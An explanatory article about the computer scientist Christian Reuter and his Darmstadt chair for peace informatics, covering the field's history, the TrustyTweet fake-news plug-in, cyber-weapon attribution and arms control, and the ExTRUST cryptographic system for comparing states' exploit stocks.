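# Christian Reuter and peace informatics: research agenda and public positions

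## From crisis informatics to a chair for peace and security

Christian Reuter is a computer scientist at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. Since 2017 he has led the university's chair Science and Technology for Peace and Security (PEASEC), which studies information technology in emergencies, conflicts and wars. Reuter began in crisis informatics, the study and design of information technology, including social media, for emergencies and disasters. He has since argued that computer science also needs a branch concerned with war and peace, armament and disarmament. He called this branch "IT peace research" in 2020 and now calls it peace informatics.

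The chair belongs to an older tradition called technical peace research. Physicists, chemists, biologists and, more recently, computer scientists in this field use their training to help prevent war, limit arms and check whether states keep to their treaties. In 2019 Germany had only two university professorships in the field, including Reuter's.

### Siegen: software for emergencies nobody planned

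Reuter studied information systems, a subject between computer science and business administration, at the University of Siegen and at the École Supérieure de Commerce in Dijon. Before going into research he worked as an IT consultant with companies such as SAP, RWE and Deutsche Telekom, according to TU Darmstadt's *New at the Department* (2017). After his doctorate he stayed at Siegen as a division manager at the Institute for Information Systems and coordinated a graduate school for sustainable management.

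Reuter's doctoral thesis, *Emergent Collaboration Infrastructures* (2014), earned him a degree in economics because information systems at Siegen sits in the economics faculty. The thesis is about organisations that have to work together in ways nobody arranged beforehand. "Emergent" refers to this spontaneous cooperation in new and changing structures. In a long power cut, for example, police officers, firefighters, engineers from the electricity network and ordinary citizens all work on the same problem at once. They improvise and need information from each other's systems, but the software each of them uses was probably not built with the others in mind.

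Reuter began with fieldwork on how police, fire departments, energy network operators and citizens collaborated in crises and where their tools hindered them. He used the findings to develop concepts and software to support this work, then evaluated what he had built. His thesis collects papers for journals and conferences. One chapter classifies the ways people use social software in crises, another examines how organisations improvise together, and a third covers the quality of information assembled by several parties. The improvisation paper appeared at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Research this close to particular organisations is good at showing where a tool fails a fire department, but it is less useful for judging how common the same failure is elsewhere. A prototype that works in a trial may also still fail in a real disaster.

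Much of this work draws on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers around that use. Within that field, Reuter works on safety-critical systems, where people can die if someone misreads a screen.

### A field that began with the bomb

Technical peace research dates from the late 1940s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building nuclear arsenals and physics became a matter of high policy. Reuter, Altmann and colleagues (2020) tell its history in *Interdisciplinary Contributions to Natural Science/Technical Peace Research*. Reuter's three co-authors cover the field's classic subjects. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, assesses new military technology, Malte Göttsche works on nuclear verification, and Mirko Himmel works on biological and chemical weapons.

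Their account starts with the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955, which called for nuclear disarmament and the rejection of war in general. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain met at Pugwash in Canada to discuss disarmament strategies, and the Pugwash conferences have continued since. Also in 1957, leading West German physicists and chemists issued the Göttingen Declaration against the government's plan to give the new German army nuclear weapons. American universities set up research groups in the 1960s. In Germany, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker founded a research centre on global issues, and small groups in Bochum, Darmstadt, Hamburg and Kiel followed in the 1980s. In 1996, researchers founded the Research Association for Science, Disarmament and International Security (FONAS).

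The daily work is easiest to see in verification, which means checking that parties to an arms control agreement keep to it. A ban on nuclear tests is worth little unless seismologists can tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Plants that reprocess spent nuclear fuel can supply plutonium for bombs, but they also release the noble gas krypton-85, so air measurements can expose an undeclared plant. Other problems were still open in 2020. If a state shows inspectors a warhead before dismantling it, the inspectors need instruments to establish whether it is genuine. *Zur naturwissenschaftlich-technischen Friedens- und Konfliktforschung*, a German article by Reuter, Altmann and colleagues (2020), lists such instruments among the systems that researchers had yet to develop.

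Such work takes years and looks much like ordinary physics. Governments also ask questions that need quick answers and that no physicist can settle alone, such as whether missile defence in space could ever work well enough for states to do without deterrence. The four authors think both kinds of work depend on knowledge and methods that somebody maintains over the long term.

### Darmstadt

TU Darmstadt first filled an endowed professorship for Science and Technology for Peace and Security in 2010, in the biology department, but the appointment lasted only a few months. Seven years later, the university appointed Reuter to a corresponding chair in computer science. He is also affiliated with the Department of History and Social Sciences.

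Much of the research plan that TU Darmstadt published on his arrival reads like crisis informatics in a new setting. His thesis dealt with energy network operators, and the plan broadens that topic to the vulnerability of critical infrastructure, including electricity, mobile communications and the food supply. The plan also continues his interest in social media, extending it from disasters to conflicts between countries. Safety-critical human-computer interaction remains a separate topic under the same name.

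Reuter also kept the order of work from the Siegen thesis after the move. In TU Darmstadt's interview *Computer science for peace* (2020), he says that "the starting point is always a deficit" and describes a group that does empirical social research before it develops a technical solution. One of his examples is manipulation of opinion on social media during conflicts. The group examines how people use these platforms and which narratives they spread, and it has developed TrustyTweet, a browser plug-in that points out signs of fake news to the reader.

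Crisis informatics assumes that users share a goal, which is less safe to assume in peace and security. Firefighters and network engineers in a blackout want the same outcome, and better software helps them reach it. In a conflict between states, someone benefits from confusion and may use the software to cause it. Reuter concedes part of this in the same interview, where he says that software is relatively easy to adapt to unintended purposes, which makes safeguards against misuse especially hard in information technology. Careful observation of users, the great strength of crisis informatics, helps less when the user of concern is an adversary who wants to stay hidden.

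According to the author's note in his *Information Technology for Peace and Security*, Reuter has since taken a second doctorate, in security policy, at Radboud University Nijmegen. The university's pages still gave him a single doctoral title in September 2020, so the second degree is probably more recent. It fits his remark in that month's interview that researchers who work across disciplines must also win acceptance within each of them, which usually means extra effort.

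### Offices

Most of Reuter's roles outside the chair are coordinating or advisory. The one closest to arms control is in the Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR), which links TU Darmstadt, the University of Giessen and PRIF, a peace research institute in Frankfurt. The cluster began in 2023 with Reuter as a cooperation partner, according to the science news service idw. It studies new technologies and drafts recommendations for stronger arms control, with funding from Germany's Foreign Office. Reuter and the political scientist Niklas Schörnig jointly lead a CNTR group on topics including cyber operations, military AI, human enhancement and quantum computing. According to PRIF's *Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR)*, these need new thinking because the traditional instrument of arms control, a numerical ceiling, is difficult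 or virtually impossible to apply to any of them.

Reuter was deputy speaker of CYSEC, TU Darmstadt's grouping for cybersecurity and privacy research, from 2021 and became its speaker at the end of April 2026, according to the university's *Profile Topic Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026). The speaker and deputy form its coordination team. PEASEC also has close ties to IANUS, Darmstadt's interdisciplinary network for science, technology and peace, whose 2026 prizes went to work on subjects including nuclear security and digital violence against activists. PEASEC lists TraCe, a research centre on political violence, among its projects. These ties to IANUS and TraCe are between research groups and do not in themselves give Reuter an office in either.

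Reuter has also held several posts in the German Informatics Society (GI), the professional association of computer scientists. By 2017 he was founding speaker of its section on human-machine interaction in safety-critical systems. In October 2020 he sat on the steering committee of the section "Usable Safety & Security", part of the society's human-computer interaction division, according to TU Darmstadt's *CYSEC- und CROSSING-PI Prof. Christian Reuter als Experte zu Usable Security* (2020). Sections group members by subject, so these posts give influence over what a specialist community discusses. In 2025 he succeeded Dieter Fellner as GI ambassador for TU Darmstadt. PEASEC's *Professor Christian Reuter Appointed GI Ambassador* describes ambassadors as local contacts who reach out to students, coordinate events and promote the society's competitions, workshops and funding programmes.

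Reuter has also stayed involved in the field of his Siegen thesis. A 2026 news headline on PEASEC's *Events for 14. October 2025* page lists him as a member of the advisory board of the Hessian fire service association, which uses the board to bring politicians and businesses together. As a member, he can advise the state's fire services but has no authority over them.

### The case for permanent posts

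In December 2016, prompted by the German parliament, the federal research ministry asked the German Science and Humanities Council (Wissenschaftsrat), the country's most important advisory body on science policy, to evaluate peace and conflict research as a whole. The council collected data from 18 university and 17 non-university institutions and adopted its report, *Empfehlungen zur Weiterentwicklung der Friedens- und Konfliktforschung*, in July 2019. Its findings on the discipline were mostly positive. The council counted 32 professorships at around twenty universities and judged the political-science core well staffed by international standards.

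The council found a glaring loss of expertise on the technical side, where Germany had long been a leader. There were two professorships, at Hamburg and Darmstadt, and a fixed-term junior professorship at Aachen. As experienced researchers retired, universities had mostly cut their posts or given them to other subjects, and hardly any young researchers were ready to replace them. The Foreign Office had written to the council about its growing need for advice on nuclear and conventional verification, chemical and biological agents, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The council concluded that German research could no longer meet that need.

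Germany was spending heavily on cybersecurity at the time, with new or growing institutes in Saarbrücken, Bochum, Darmstadt, Karlsruhe and Munich. The council took this into account but concluded that the institutes did not cover everything the ministries needed to know, because they worked mostly from a technical angle and did not systematically bring in the social sciences. This gap is the main argument for a chair like Reuter's, which would be hard to justify if knowing how to secure a network were enough to advise on a cyber arms treaty.

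The council advised the federal and state governments to expand the field in at least two places where it already existed, normally with two permanent leadership posts in each, plus fixed-term posts for younger researchers. It recommended giving priority to physicists and computer scientists, who would work closely with social scientists.

Reuter, Altmann, Göttsche and Himmel answered the council in May 2020, in the German article that also lists the unsolved verification problems. They agree emphatically with the council and explain why universities will not repair the damage by themselves. They argue that the field is too small to develop new structures without help. It also straddles faculties, so no single department regards it as its own, and the institutes outside the universities lean towards either natural or social science. When a professor in another subject retires, a department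 is therefore extremely unlikely to turn the vacancy into a chair for technical peace research. They say the money has to be permanent and come from outside, and they want several strong sites, each with several leadership posts. Darmstadt's gap between 2010 and 2017 fits their argument fairly well, although they do not use it as evidence.

Reuter made the same complaint on his own a few months later. In the September 2020 interview, he told TU Darmstadt that this research was underrepresented at German universities and permanently established only in Hamburg and Darmstadt, while arms treaties were collapsing and new threats were appearing in cyberspace.

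All four authors were asking for posts in their own field, and one of them later got one, which is a reason for some caution. The shortage of people still looks well established, because the council had identified it first and the Foreign Office, which uses the advice, had complained independently. The effects of the shortage are less clear, since the reply gives no example of a decision that went wrong for lack of a physicist or a computer scientist.

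Some posts have followed. Hamburg appointed the geographer Benno Fladvad to a tenure-track professorship in natural science peace research, with a focus on climate and security (Latos, 2023, *Dr. Benno Fladvad joins the MIN Faculty*). In June 2024 Göttsche left the Aachen junior professorship for a new chair in Darmstadt's physics department, which the university's president presented as a direct response to the 2019 advice. A CNTR laboratory with radiation detectors and 3D printers opened at TU Darmstadt in January 2026. Counting Reuter's, there are now at least three professorships, or four if Hamburg's older chair, from 2006, is still among them. Nobody appears to have repeated the council's national count.

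Darmstadt now has the two professors per site that the Wissenschaftsrat recommended. It is unclear whether the second chair will be permanent. According to TU Darmstadt's *Forschen für nukleare Rüstungskontrolle* (2024), the Foreign Office is initially funding it as part of a four-year cluster. In 2019 the Wissenschaftsrat welcomed earlier Foreign Office grants to the field but warned that such temporary funding would not secure the research permanently.

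## Peace informatics: its definition, challenges and methods

In 2020, three years after taking the Darmstadt chair, Reuter defined its subject in *Towards IT Peace Research*, a single-author article in the German journal *Sicherheit und Frieden*. He gave the field two aims: to study empirically what information technology does in peace and conflict, and to design technology that helps prevent war and escalation. In *Definition und ausgewählte Publikationen*, PEASEC still refers readers to this article for the definition of peace informatics, so this is a new name for the same field.

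The empirical work includes a study of undersea cables, which carry 98% of international internet traffic. Jonas Franken led the study at PEASEC, with Reuter as a co-author. The researchers modelled the cable network from public data, simulated three kinds of failure, and found that 15 states and overseas territories were highly vulnerable and another 28 were partly vulnerable. In its design work, the group has built a system that states could use to compare their secret stocks of exploits, which are code or methods for breaking into computers through a flaw.

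### Why two disciplines

In *Beitrag zur Entwicklung der IT-Friedensforschung*, a notice about the 2020 article, PEASEC asks whether the field belongs to computer science, to peace and conflict research, or to both. Reuter places it in both, because each discipline had covered only part of the problem. According to *Zur Schnittmenge von Informatik mit Friedens- und Sicherheitsforschung* (Reuter, Riebe and colleagues, 2022), political research dealt mainly with arms control and the concept of cyber war, while technical researchers classified attacks and developed forensic methods for tracing them. Anyone drafting a treaty on cyber weapons would need political knowledge of why states arm and what inspections they tolerate, and technical knowledge of what an inspector could find on a military server.

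With these two aims, the field is both research on peace and research for peace. Peace researchers can combine the two as medical researchers do, who study disease and also want to cure it. Few people think that wanting a cure disqualifies medical researchers, provided they run proper trials and report the failures.

The comparison is weaker on what counts as success, because people agree more about health than about peace. Peace researchers distinguish negative peace, the absence of direct violence, from positive peace, which also requires an end to structural violence, the harm done by social arrangements such as poverty and exclusion. Software that calms a conflict serves negative peace, but it may also help an authoritarian government preserve an unjust order. Designers face a similar difficulty with darknets, networks that hide who is using them. Reuter, Aal and colleagues (2024), in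 *Outlook*, note that activists use them to report from authoritarian countries, while other people use them to trade exploits or spread propaganda. Anyone who weakens or strengthens such a network is choosing between goods, and empirical research cannot determine which should take priority. The two aims seem compatible if researchers say which peace they mean and then measure whether their technology brings it closer.

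### Seven challenges

Reuter's article names seven challenges for the field. They mostly concern conflict in cyberspace:

- Cyber forces create uncertainty. Many states are building them, and none can see clearly what the others are able to do.
- The actors vary. Soldiers, spies, criminals and activists can use much the same methods, and an outsider often cannot tell which of them is at work.
- Attribution, finding out and showing who carried out an attack, is difficult. A satellite can see a rocket launch, but a hacker can hide or lay a false trail.
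- Verification and transparency are hard to achieve, because a state that shows inspectors its exploits may lose the advantage they give.
- Information technology is dual-use, so the same software or knowledge can serve civilian and military ends.
- Cyber weapons proliferate easily, since anyone with a copy of the code can make more.
- The law is unsettled. States lack shared definitions of basic terms, including what separates cyber war from cybercrime.

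Several of these are old arms control problems. The uncertainty is an example of the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours see a threat, and they arm too. Dual use also has a long history, as Reuter told TU Darmstadt in 2020. Scientists in the 1950s and 1960s were already considering how to keep nuclear power from supplying material for bombs. Nuclear experts have worked on verification and proliferation for just as long, and lawyers have had to catch up with new weapons before.

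Software makes old arms control problems harder. In the outlook's discussion of cyber forces, Reuter and colleagues point out that states can duplicate cyber weapons easily and keep their properties secret before use, and that no clear line separates espionage from attack. Inspectors can count missiles, but a count of exploits would mean little because each can be copied any number of times. Attribution seems the problem most specific to software, at least as an everyday problem. The variety of actors is only partly new. Armed groups and smugglers worried arms controllers long before the internet, but a nuclear arsenal required the resources of a state, while a successful break-in may take only a few skilled people.

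This sorting gives some support to the two-part definition. For the old problems, researchers can try to adapt old remedies, such as the agreements between European states to exchange military information about their conventional forces. When copying or concealment is the obstacle, they need new technical methods, which a political scientist is unlikely to invent alone. But the list of seven challenges is narrower than the definition, because it omits manipulation on social media, a topic Reuter used in the same year to explain his group's work.

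### What changed by 2024

The new name came into use gradually. In November 2020, PEASEC still listed "Information Technology for Peace and Security" among the topics on its home page. By May 2022, it listed "Peace Informatics and Technical Peace Research" instead. The term "peace informatics" has the same form as "crisis informatics".

Reuter's textbook, *Information Technology for Peace and Security*, went through the same change. In the first edition (2019), he and three co-authors introduced the field as IT peace research. The corresponding chapter in the second edition (2024) is titled "Peace Informatics: Bridging Peace and Conflict Studies with Computer Science". PEASEC credits it to Reuter, Anja-Liisa Gonsior, Thea Riebe and Marc-André Kaufhold. They first define terms such as peace, cyber war and espionage, then introduce the parent disciplines. Artificial intelligence has its own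 section, alongside computer science and cybersecurity.

The newer chapter keeps the themes of the 2020 list but shifts their emphasis somewhat. According to the summary in the outlook, the four authors stress the growing potential of cyberattacks and the need for basic definitions, since states can hardly agree on rules for military and intelligence use of IT without them. They also want developers to consider how technology can help build peace, which goes beyond the seven challenges' focus on limiting harm.

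The rest of the book changed more visibly. *Teaching Peace Informatics* (Reuter, Riebe and colleagues, 2024) sets out the old arrangement of seven parts and the new one of eight. AI now has its own part, with only two chapters, and shares a lecture with infrastructure in the Darmstadt course. One chapter, by Niklas Schörnig, covers unmanned systems, which the earlier course outline placed under arms control. The other, by Thomas Reinhold and Reuter, covers AI and cyber weapons. Attribution moved into the arms control part, where it arguably belongs, since a ban is hard to enforce against an unknown offender. The second edition also has a chapter by Lisa Schirch on digital peacebuilding, a subject missing from the earlier outline. The relation between safety and security is no longer treated separately and now appears as a section within other chapters.

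The outlook chapter has 21 authors, each responsible for the future of their own topic, so its predictions are not necessarily Reuter's. The passage on his chapter with Reinhold comes closest to his own position. AI makes offensive cyber tools more automated and arms control harder, but it could also help with verification, where inspectors search huge amounts of data for a few signs of cheating. The passage describes this area as "uncharted territory" and the long-term results as questionable. On attribution, the topic of Klaus-Peter Saalbach's chapter, the outlook expresses somewhat more confidence that AI tools can collect and analyse intelligence about attackers, although attackers will still have ways to mislead investigators.

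Two years later the idea was still at an early stage in German policy advice. The Friedensgutachten (2026), an annual report by German peace research institutes, recommends that Germany hold a workshop to explore the possibilities and difficulties of AI in verification. Its main concern is international acceptance, since an inspector's software is of little use if the inspected state rejects its findings.

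Peace informatics is the computer science branch of technical peace research, an older and broader label that is still in use. The *Handbuch Frieden*, a German reference work that Reuter's group counts among the established textbooks of peace research, has a 2026 chapter on technical peace research.

### TrustyTweet: the method at small scale

TrustyTweet, the fake-news plug-in Reuter mentioned in his 2020 interview, is an example of how the group works. It runs in Firefox and checks Twitter posts. According to PEASEC's *TU Darmstadt presents a Firefox plugin to assist in Fake News detection*, Katrin Hartwig developed it in a lab course that Reuter led. She is also the lead author of the paper about it.

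*TrustyTweet* (Hartwig and Reuter, 2019) starts from a weakness in existing tools, most of which used machine learning or lists of unreliable websites to label a message as false without telling the reader why. A reader who already believes the message may see such a label as an attempt at persuasion and believe the message even more, a form of resistance psychologists call reactance. One app did give reasons, but its users had to answer 19 questions about every text they wanted to check.

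The plug-in therefore gives no verdict. It looks for six signs that earlier studies had mostly linked to doubtful content:

- several words or letters in capitals in a row
- excessive punctuation, such as a string of exclamation marks
- wrong punctuation at the end of a sentence
- many or attention-grabbing emoticons
- a default account picture
- no official verification mark on the account

A box beside the tweet lists the signs the plug-in has found, and moving the mouse over one highlights the words that triggered it. Readers can open an explanation of each sign or switch that sign off. Hartwig and Reuter call this a white-box approach because the user can see every step. They hoped that regular users would learn the signs and eventually stop needing the plug-in.

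They tested it in three rounds, with 6, 5 and 16 participants, and improved the design after each. Participants thought aloud while doing tasks on prepared tweets and then on real ones from a politician and a German news outlet. In the final round, 13 of the 16 found the plug-in helpful. The other three said they did not need it because they already looked for such signs themselves. None felt patronised, and all could match a warning to the right part of a tweet, although four had trouble finding the button that opens and closes the box. One participant worried about false alarms, such as warnings about ordinary people without a verification mark, and expected to start ignoring the plug-in.

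Hartwig and Reuter conclude that the approach supports users without creating reactance and encourages learning. The interviews are decent evidence on reactance, although people tend to be kind to a prototype when its makers will hear the recording. The evidence for learning is much weaker. Sessions in the last round averaged 11 minutes, and one participant could imagine learning from the plug-in, but the study did not measure whether anyone became better at telling true tweets from false ones. All 27 participants were between 21 and 34 years old, and 19 were university students. Hartwig and Reuter call for a larger quantitative study with a wider range of users.

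The bigger problem, at least for peace research, is that the chosen signs detect sloppy writing. The plug-in would flag a football fan celebrating in capitals but miss a government propagandist with good punctuation and a verified account. It also does not check images or videos. Hartwig and Reuter (2023), in *Countering Fake News Technically*, accept that black-box systems detect false news much more accurately, and see avoiding reactance as the advantage of white-box tools. That trade-off is reasonable for teaching students to read carefully, but less attractive against an opponent who can read the list of six signs and avoid them.

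Later work moved towards content. In *Misleading information in crises*, Hartwig, Schmid and colleagues analysed 2,382 German tweets to develop content-based indicators. Another study by the group applied the approach to TikTok and asked adolescents to assess it. In *Informatik für den Frieden*, Reuter, Franken and colleagues (2024) report that indicators within videos can help viewers judge them, and that transparency again mattered. They also place false news under "crisis informatics and information warfare", separately from peace informatics. TrustyTweet thus shows how the group works, but it is weak evidence that peace informatics can prevent escalation. Nobody tested it in a conflict, and its makers measured usability and perceived helpfulness, which are at best early steps towards peace.

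### Teaching it, and getting it recognised

Reuter's group has taught the subject since the winter of 2018/19, in a course with the same title as the textbook. The course brings together Darmstadt students of computer science, IT security and information systems with students of peace and conflict research, in cooperation with Goethe University Frankfurt. Between 50 and 150 people attend the lectures. In the exercises, which involve no programming, students classify real cyber operations or explain what the militarisation of cyberspace means and what risks it brings, then present their answers to the others.

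After four winters, Reuter and colleagues reported good marks from the students, between 1.67 and 1.89 for the lecture and between 1.88 and 2.23 for the exercise, on a German scale where 1 is best. The marks are based on 87 and 98 evaluation forms, a modest share of the audience if the totals cover all four winters. In the comments, computer science students remarked year after year that this was their first course without a "right or wrong". Some participants wanted more technology and less politics, while another asked for "less cyber". One found the lecture almost impossible to follow without having read the book.

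The teachers learned that concrete cases and theories of limited scope worked better, because both groups could use them. Grand theories of international relations did little for the computer scientists, and specialised technical detail did little for the peace researchers. Students also tended to pick exercise questions from their own field, so they took turns at being the expert. The exam gave everyone the same essay-like questions. This format was more familiar to the peace researchers, so the exercises had to teach the computer scientists how to argue in writing.

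Researchers face a similar difficulty when they seek the acceptance in both disciplines that Reuter considers necessary. A computer scientist may ask what is technically new about a plug-in that counts exclamation marks, and a political scientist may ask what it has to do with war. So far, the group has responded by publishing in both disciplines. PEASEC lists work in *Geopolitics* and *Global Society* as well as in the *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*, a technical society's journal, and the TikTok study appeared at CHI. These publications show that specialists in each discipline accept individual papers. They are weaker evidence that those specialists accept peace informatics as a field, since a reviewer can approve a good study of cables or videos without considering whether the field is legitimate.

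In March 2020 Marion Birch, who comes from outside computing, recommended the first edition of Reuter's textbook in the journal *Medicine, Conflict and Survival*, both to students and to people who are not learning about IT. Wider teaching would be a better sign of recognition. Reuter and colleagues think that chairs working mainly within a single discipline could teach a course from the textbook and bring in outside experts for current topics.

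## Cyber conflict and the control of cyber weapons

In his September 2020 interview with TU Darmstadt, Reuter said that a cyber weapon is usually a security flaw in software or hardware, together with code that exploits it, and is nothing like the weapons in the Star Wars films. A state that wants to use the flaw in a conflict keeps it secret from the manufacturer. The manufacturer then has no reason to fix it, and everyone who uses the product stays exposed. Reuter gave the example of an attacker who targets the energy supply as well as the missile base.

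A state can also lose control of the exploits it hoards. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023), which Reuter co-wrote, cites the example of EternalBlue. The US National Security Agency developed this exploit, unknown people stole and published it, and in May 2017 attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked users' files and disrupted British hospitals. Disclosing a flaw shortens the danger, but users remain exposed until they install the repair, and most of WannaCry's victims had not installed the one Microsoft released two months before the attack.

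Reuter also said in the interview that harmful activity between countries in cyberspace had become the norm, and he warned of "a dangerous normalisation of constant harmful attacks and hybrid conflicts", which mix military and non-military means. He was concerned that these attacks erode trust between states even when no single attack is serious enough to start a war.

### Who did it?

Asked whether anyone can trace such attacks, Reuter answered, "In general, we are unable to track them." He gave the example of the December 2017 hack of the German government's network, which nobody had fully explained by 2020. His article on IT peace research, also from 2020, is more cautious and acknowledges that attribution has made progress.

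The article is closer to the truth. In spring 2020, some months before the interview, German prosecutors obtained an arrest warrant for a Russian military intelligence officer over the 2015 hack of the Bundestag. So investigators can sometimes name a suspect, although in this case it took five years. The two statements are more consistent if "track" means tracing an attack quickly and with evidence that other states accept. A government deciding whether to retaliate has only days, and it may not want to publish evidence that would reveal its own spying.

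Reuter has suggested an independent international body for attribution, which would address the second difficulty. A finding from such a body would carry more weight than an accusation from the victim or its allies. But the best evidence often comes from intelligence services, which seem unlikely to share it with an organisation that includes rival states. The body would probably work best in cases where private security firms and the victims hold most of the evidence.

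He has also called for a ban on counter-attacks by companies. Attackers usually work through computers they have taken over, so a company that strikes back may hit a hospital or university instead of the attacker. If it does hit the attacker, and the attacker is a foreign military unit, the company has entered a conflict between states. The argument for the ban is strong as long as attribution remains slow, and faster attribution would weaken it only partly.

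### Is it war?

The political scientist Thomas Rid objects to the vocabulary of cyber war. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), he argues that an act of war has to be violent, serve as a means to an end and have a political purpose. No known cyber attack met all three conditions. He classes politically motivated attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, all of which are much older than computers.

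Reuter conceded much of this in 2020, when he said that investigators often cannot tell whether an attack is crime or espionage, which would not trigger a war, or an attempt to provoke a conflict between nations. His concern about normalisation also holds if none of the attacks amounts to war. He went further in a 2024 textbook chapter with Reinhold, *From Cyber War to Cyber Peace*, which discusses the "rising probability of cyber war", according to the abstract on PEASEC's website.

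Rid's objection weakens the case for arms control more than it weakens the warnings. States have signed treaties on missiles but have never agreed to give up spying. If most of what happens in cyberspace is espionage, a treaty on cyber weapons would require intelligence services to disarm, and they have little reason to agree.

PEASEC published a statement on Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. It is written as "we" and names no individual author, so it gives the group's position and not necessarily Reuter's wording. The group warned that states were coming to treat cyber attacks as normal, both before an invasion and alongside conventional weapons, and that attackers were hitting civilian systems protected by international law. It added that malware can have unintended effects and that attacks in Ukraine could quickly endanger German or other European systems. The group asked what researchers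 could contribute and suggested early warning of crises, emergency communication and arms control for cyberspace.

The warning about spillover was sound. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack on the satellite operator Viasat also cut off remote access to thousands of wind turbines in Central Europe, although the turbines kept running. But the cyber attacks accompanied a war fought with tanks and artillery, roughly as Rid would have expected.

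### What an inspector could measure

Reinhold and colleagues note that international practice has so far been limited to transparency and confidence-building. States exchange information about threats, for instance, but do not limit or inspect each other's cyber arsenals. Reinhold and Reuter have looked for things an inspector could check without reading secret files, and suggest a military computing centre's power supply, cooling, network bandwidth and number of staff.

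The idea comes from older arms control, in which inspectors often measure a weapon's surroundings because they cannot look inside it. A state would declare the size of its facilities, and inspectors would compare the declaration with electricity meter readings. A centre that suddenly draws twice the power has probably installed more computers. These quantities are hard to fake at a large site, and measuring them reveals little about what the computers do.

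That is also the method's weakness, since a centre for weather forecasts and a centre for cyber attacks can use the same amount of electricity. A state could also rent computers from a commercial provider, spread its staff over several ordinary office buildings or move the work to a contractor. Flooding a target with traffic takes bandwidth, but an intruder with a good exploit may need only a laptop and an ordinary connection. Physical measurements might therefore reveal a large build-up of cyber forces, but they would be almost useless for counting exploits.

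### ExTRUST: comparing secrets without showing them

The group's ExTRUST system lets states compare their secret stocks of exploits. Each state learns only which of the vulnerabilities in its own stock another participant also holds. Thomas Reinhold and Philipp Kuehn of PEASEC designed the system with Reuter and two cryptographers at TU Darmstadt, Daniel Günther and Thomas Schneider.

The design is based on the assumptions that states know a flaw they keep secret also threatens their own computers, and that they are more willing to disclose it once they learn that someone else has it. A shared flaw is a poor weapon because the other side may already have protected itself, and a public fix would make it worthless to everyone.

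Suppose that state A holds flaws in a mail server, a router and a power plant controller. State B holds flaws in a phone, an office network gateway and the same router. The comparison then runs as follows:

1. Each state describes each flaw in a standard form and converts the description into a hash, a string of 256 bits that looks random. The same description always gives the same hash, so the two router entries match and the other four differ.
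2. Each state attaches two fresh random keys to every hash. One key stands for "nobody else has this" and the other for "somebody else has this too". It then sorts its three entries by hash.
3. The two states feed their entries into a joint encrypted computation, which merges them into one sorted list of six that neither state can read. The two router entries now lie next to each other.
4. The computation compares neighbouring entries. When two hashes are equal, it releases the "somebody else" key for both. Otherwise it releases the "nobody else" keys.
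5. It shuffles the released keys and shows them to both states. A recognises the "somebody else" key for its router flaw, and so does B. To A, the keys that B supplied are just random numbers.

A now knows that B has the router flaw but knows nothing about B's phone or gateway flaws. If B had only two flaws, it would add a random dummy entry to hide how many it had. With five states instead of two, A would learn that at least one other state had the flaw but not which one. The designers can also count a match only if three states share the flaw, or only if particular states, such as China and the United States, are among those that have it. Telling the router's manufacturer about the flaw remains a political decision.

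The cryptographic method is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result from their private inputs and learn nothing beyond that result, without needing a trusted third party. They write the calculation as a circuit of simple logical operations and evaluate it on scrambled data. Reinhold and colleagues chose a protocol called BMR, after its inventors Beaver, Micali and Rogaway, because it works well over slow international connections. It also protects an honest state even if all the others cheat.

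This works only if two states describe the same flaw identically. Public databases of flaws contain free text, which two people would probably word differently, so ExTRUST keeps only three items: the class of weakness from a standard catalogue, the affected product from a standard list, and the name of the faulty function. For the router, these might be a type of memory error, the model and version, and a function that reads incoming messages. If a flaw affects several products, each product gets its own entry.

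More detail would make false matches rarer, but it would also make two states more likely to describe the same flaw differently. Reinhold and colleagues would rather miss some matches than risk false ones, because a state that gave up an exploit over a false match would soon leave the system. They had not tested whether experts working separately would arrive at the same three items, and they list this as future work. This gap matters most in practice, because two analysts can easily agree that a router is faulty but disagree about which of two functions is to blame.

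Running times grow quickly with the number of states, since the dominant part of the circuit needs about 2N²uσ log(Nu) of the costly operations, where N is the number of states, u the number of entries per state and σ the length of a hash in bits. The paper gives these estimates in minutes:

| Flaws per state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 14 | 62 | 146 |
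| 500 | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

The researchers got these figures by running a random circuit of the same size on five servers with a simulated long-distance connection. They did not run ExTRUST itself, so the figures show that a calculation of this size is manageable but are weaker evidence of how a finished product would perform. Even the worst case, a little over eight hours, would be fast enough for diplomats to compare stocks once a week. Larger groups could hand the calculation to a few neutral institutions, provided those institutions do not collude.

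### Attacks on ExTRUST, and reasons to stay away

The researchers first built a simpler prototype, in which every state stored its hashes in a shared blockchain, a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. This design had its own serious flaw, because there are only about 2⁸¹ possible descriptions, few by cryptographic standards, and the likely ones are even easier to guess. A state could hash its guesses on its own computers, compare them with its copy of the record and uncover the others' secrets without anyone noticing. It could also submit a rival's hash as its own, creating a false match that might persuade the rival to give up a unique exploit.

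The encrypted version stops both attacks, because no state sees another's hashes. The computation also exposes a participant that enters unsorted data or runs a different circuit. The prototype let each state check for matches whenever it liked, but the encrypted version needs every participant for each comparison, so a state can stall the process by not taking part.

Cryptography cannot verify whether a state's entries are honest. A state could enter guesses about flaws it does not have and learn from a match that a rival holds one. Each run would allow only a limited number of guesses, but a good guess about an important system might be worth the effort. The paper discusses this trick for the prototype, and nothing in the encrypted version seems to prevent it. Reinhold and colleagues do acknowledge that several states secretly colluding could manipulate the matches.

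A state can also leave out its best exploits. Even an honest state keeps the exploits it values most, which are those nobody else has. After a match, it may prefer to protect its own routers quietly and keep using the flaw against third countries that do not take part. States with larger stocks would have more to lose. ExTRUST removes the fear of exposing secrets, which is one good reason to refuse, but it does not remove the other reasons.

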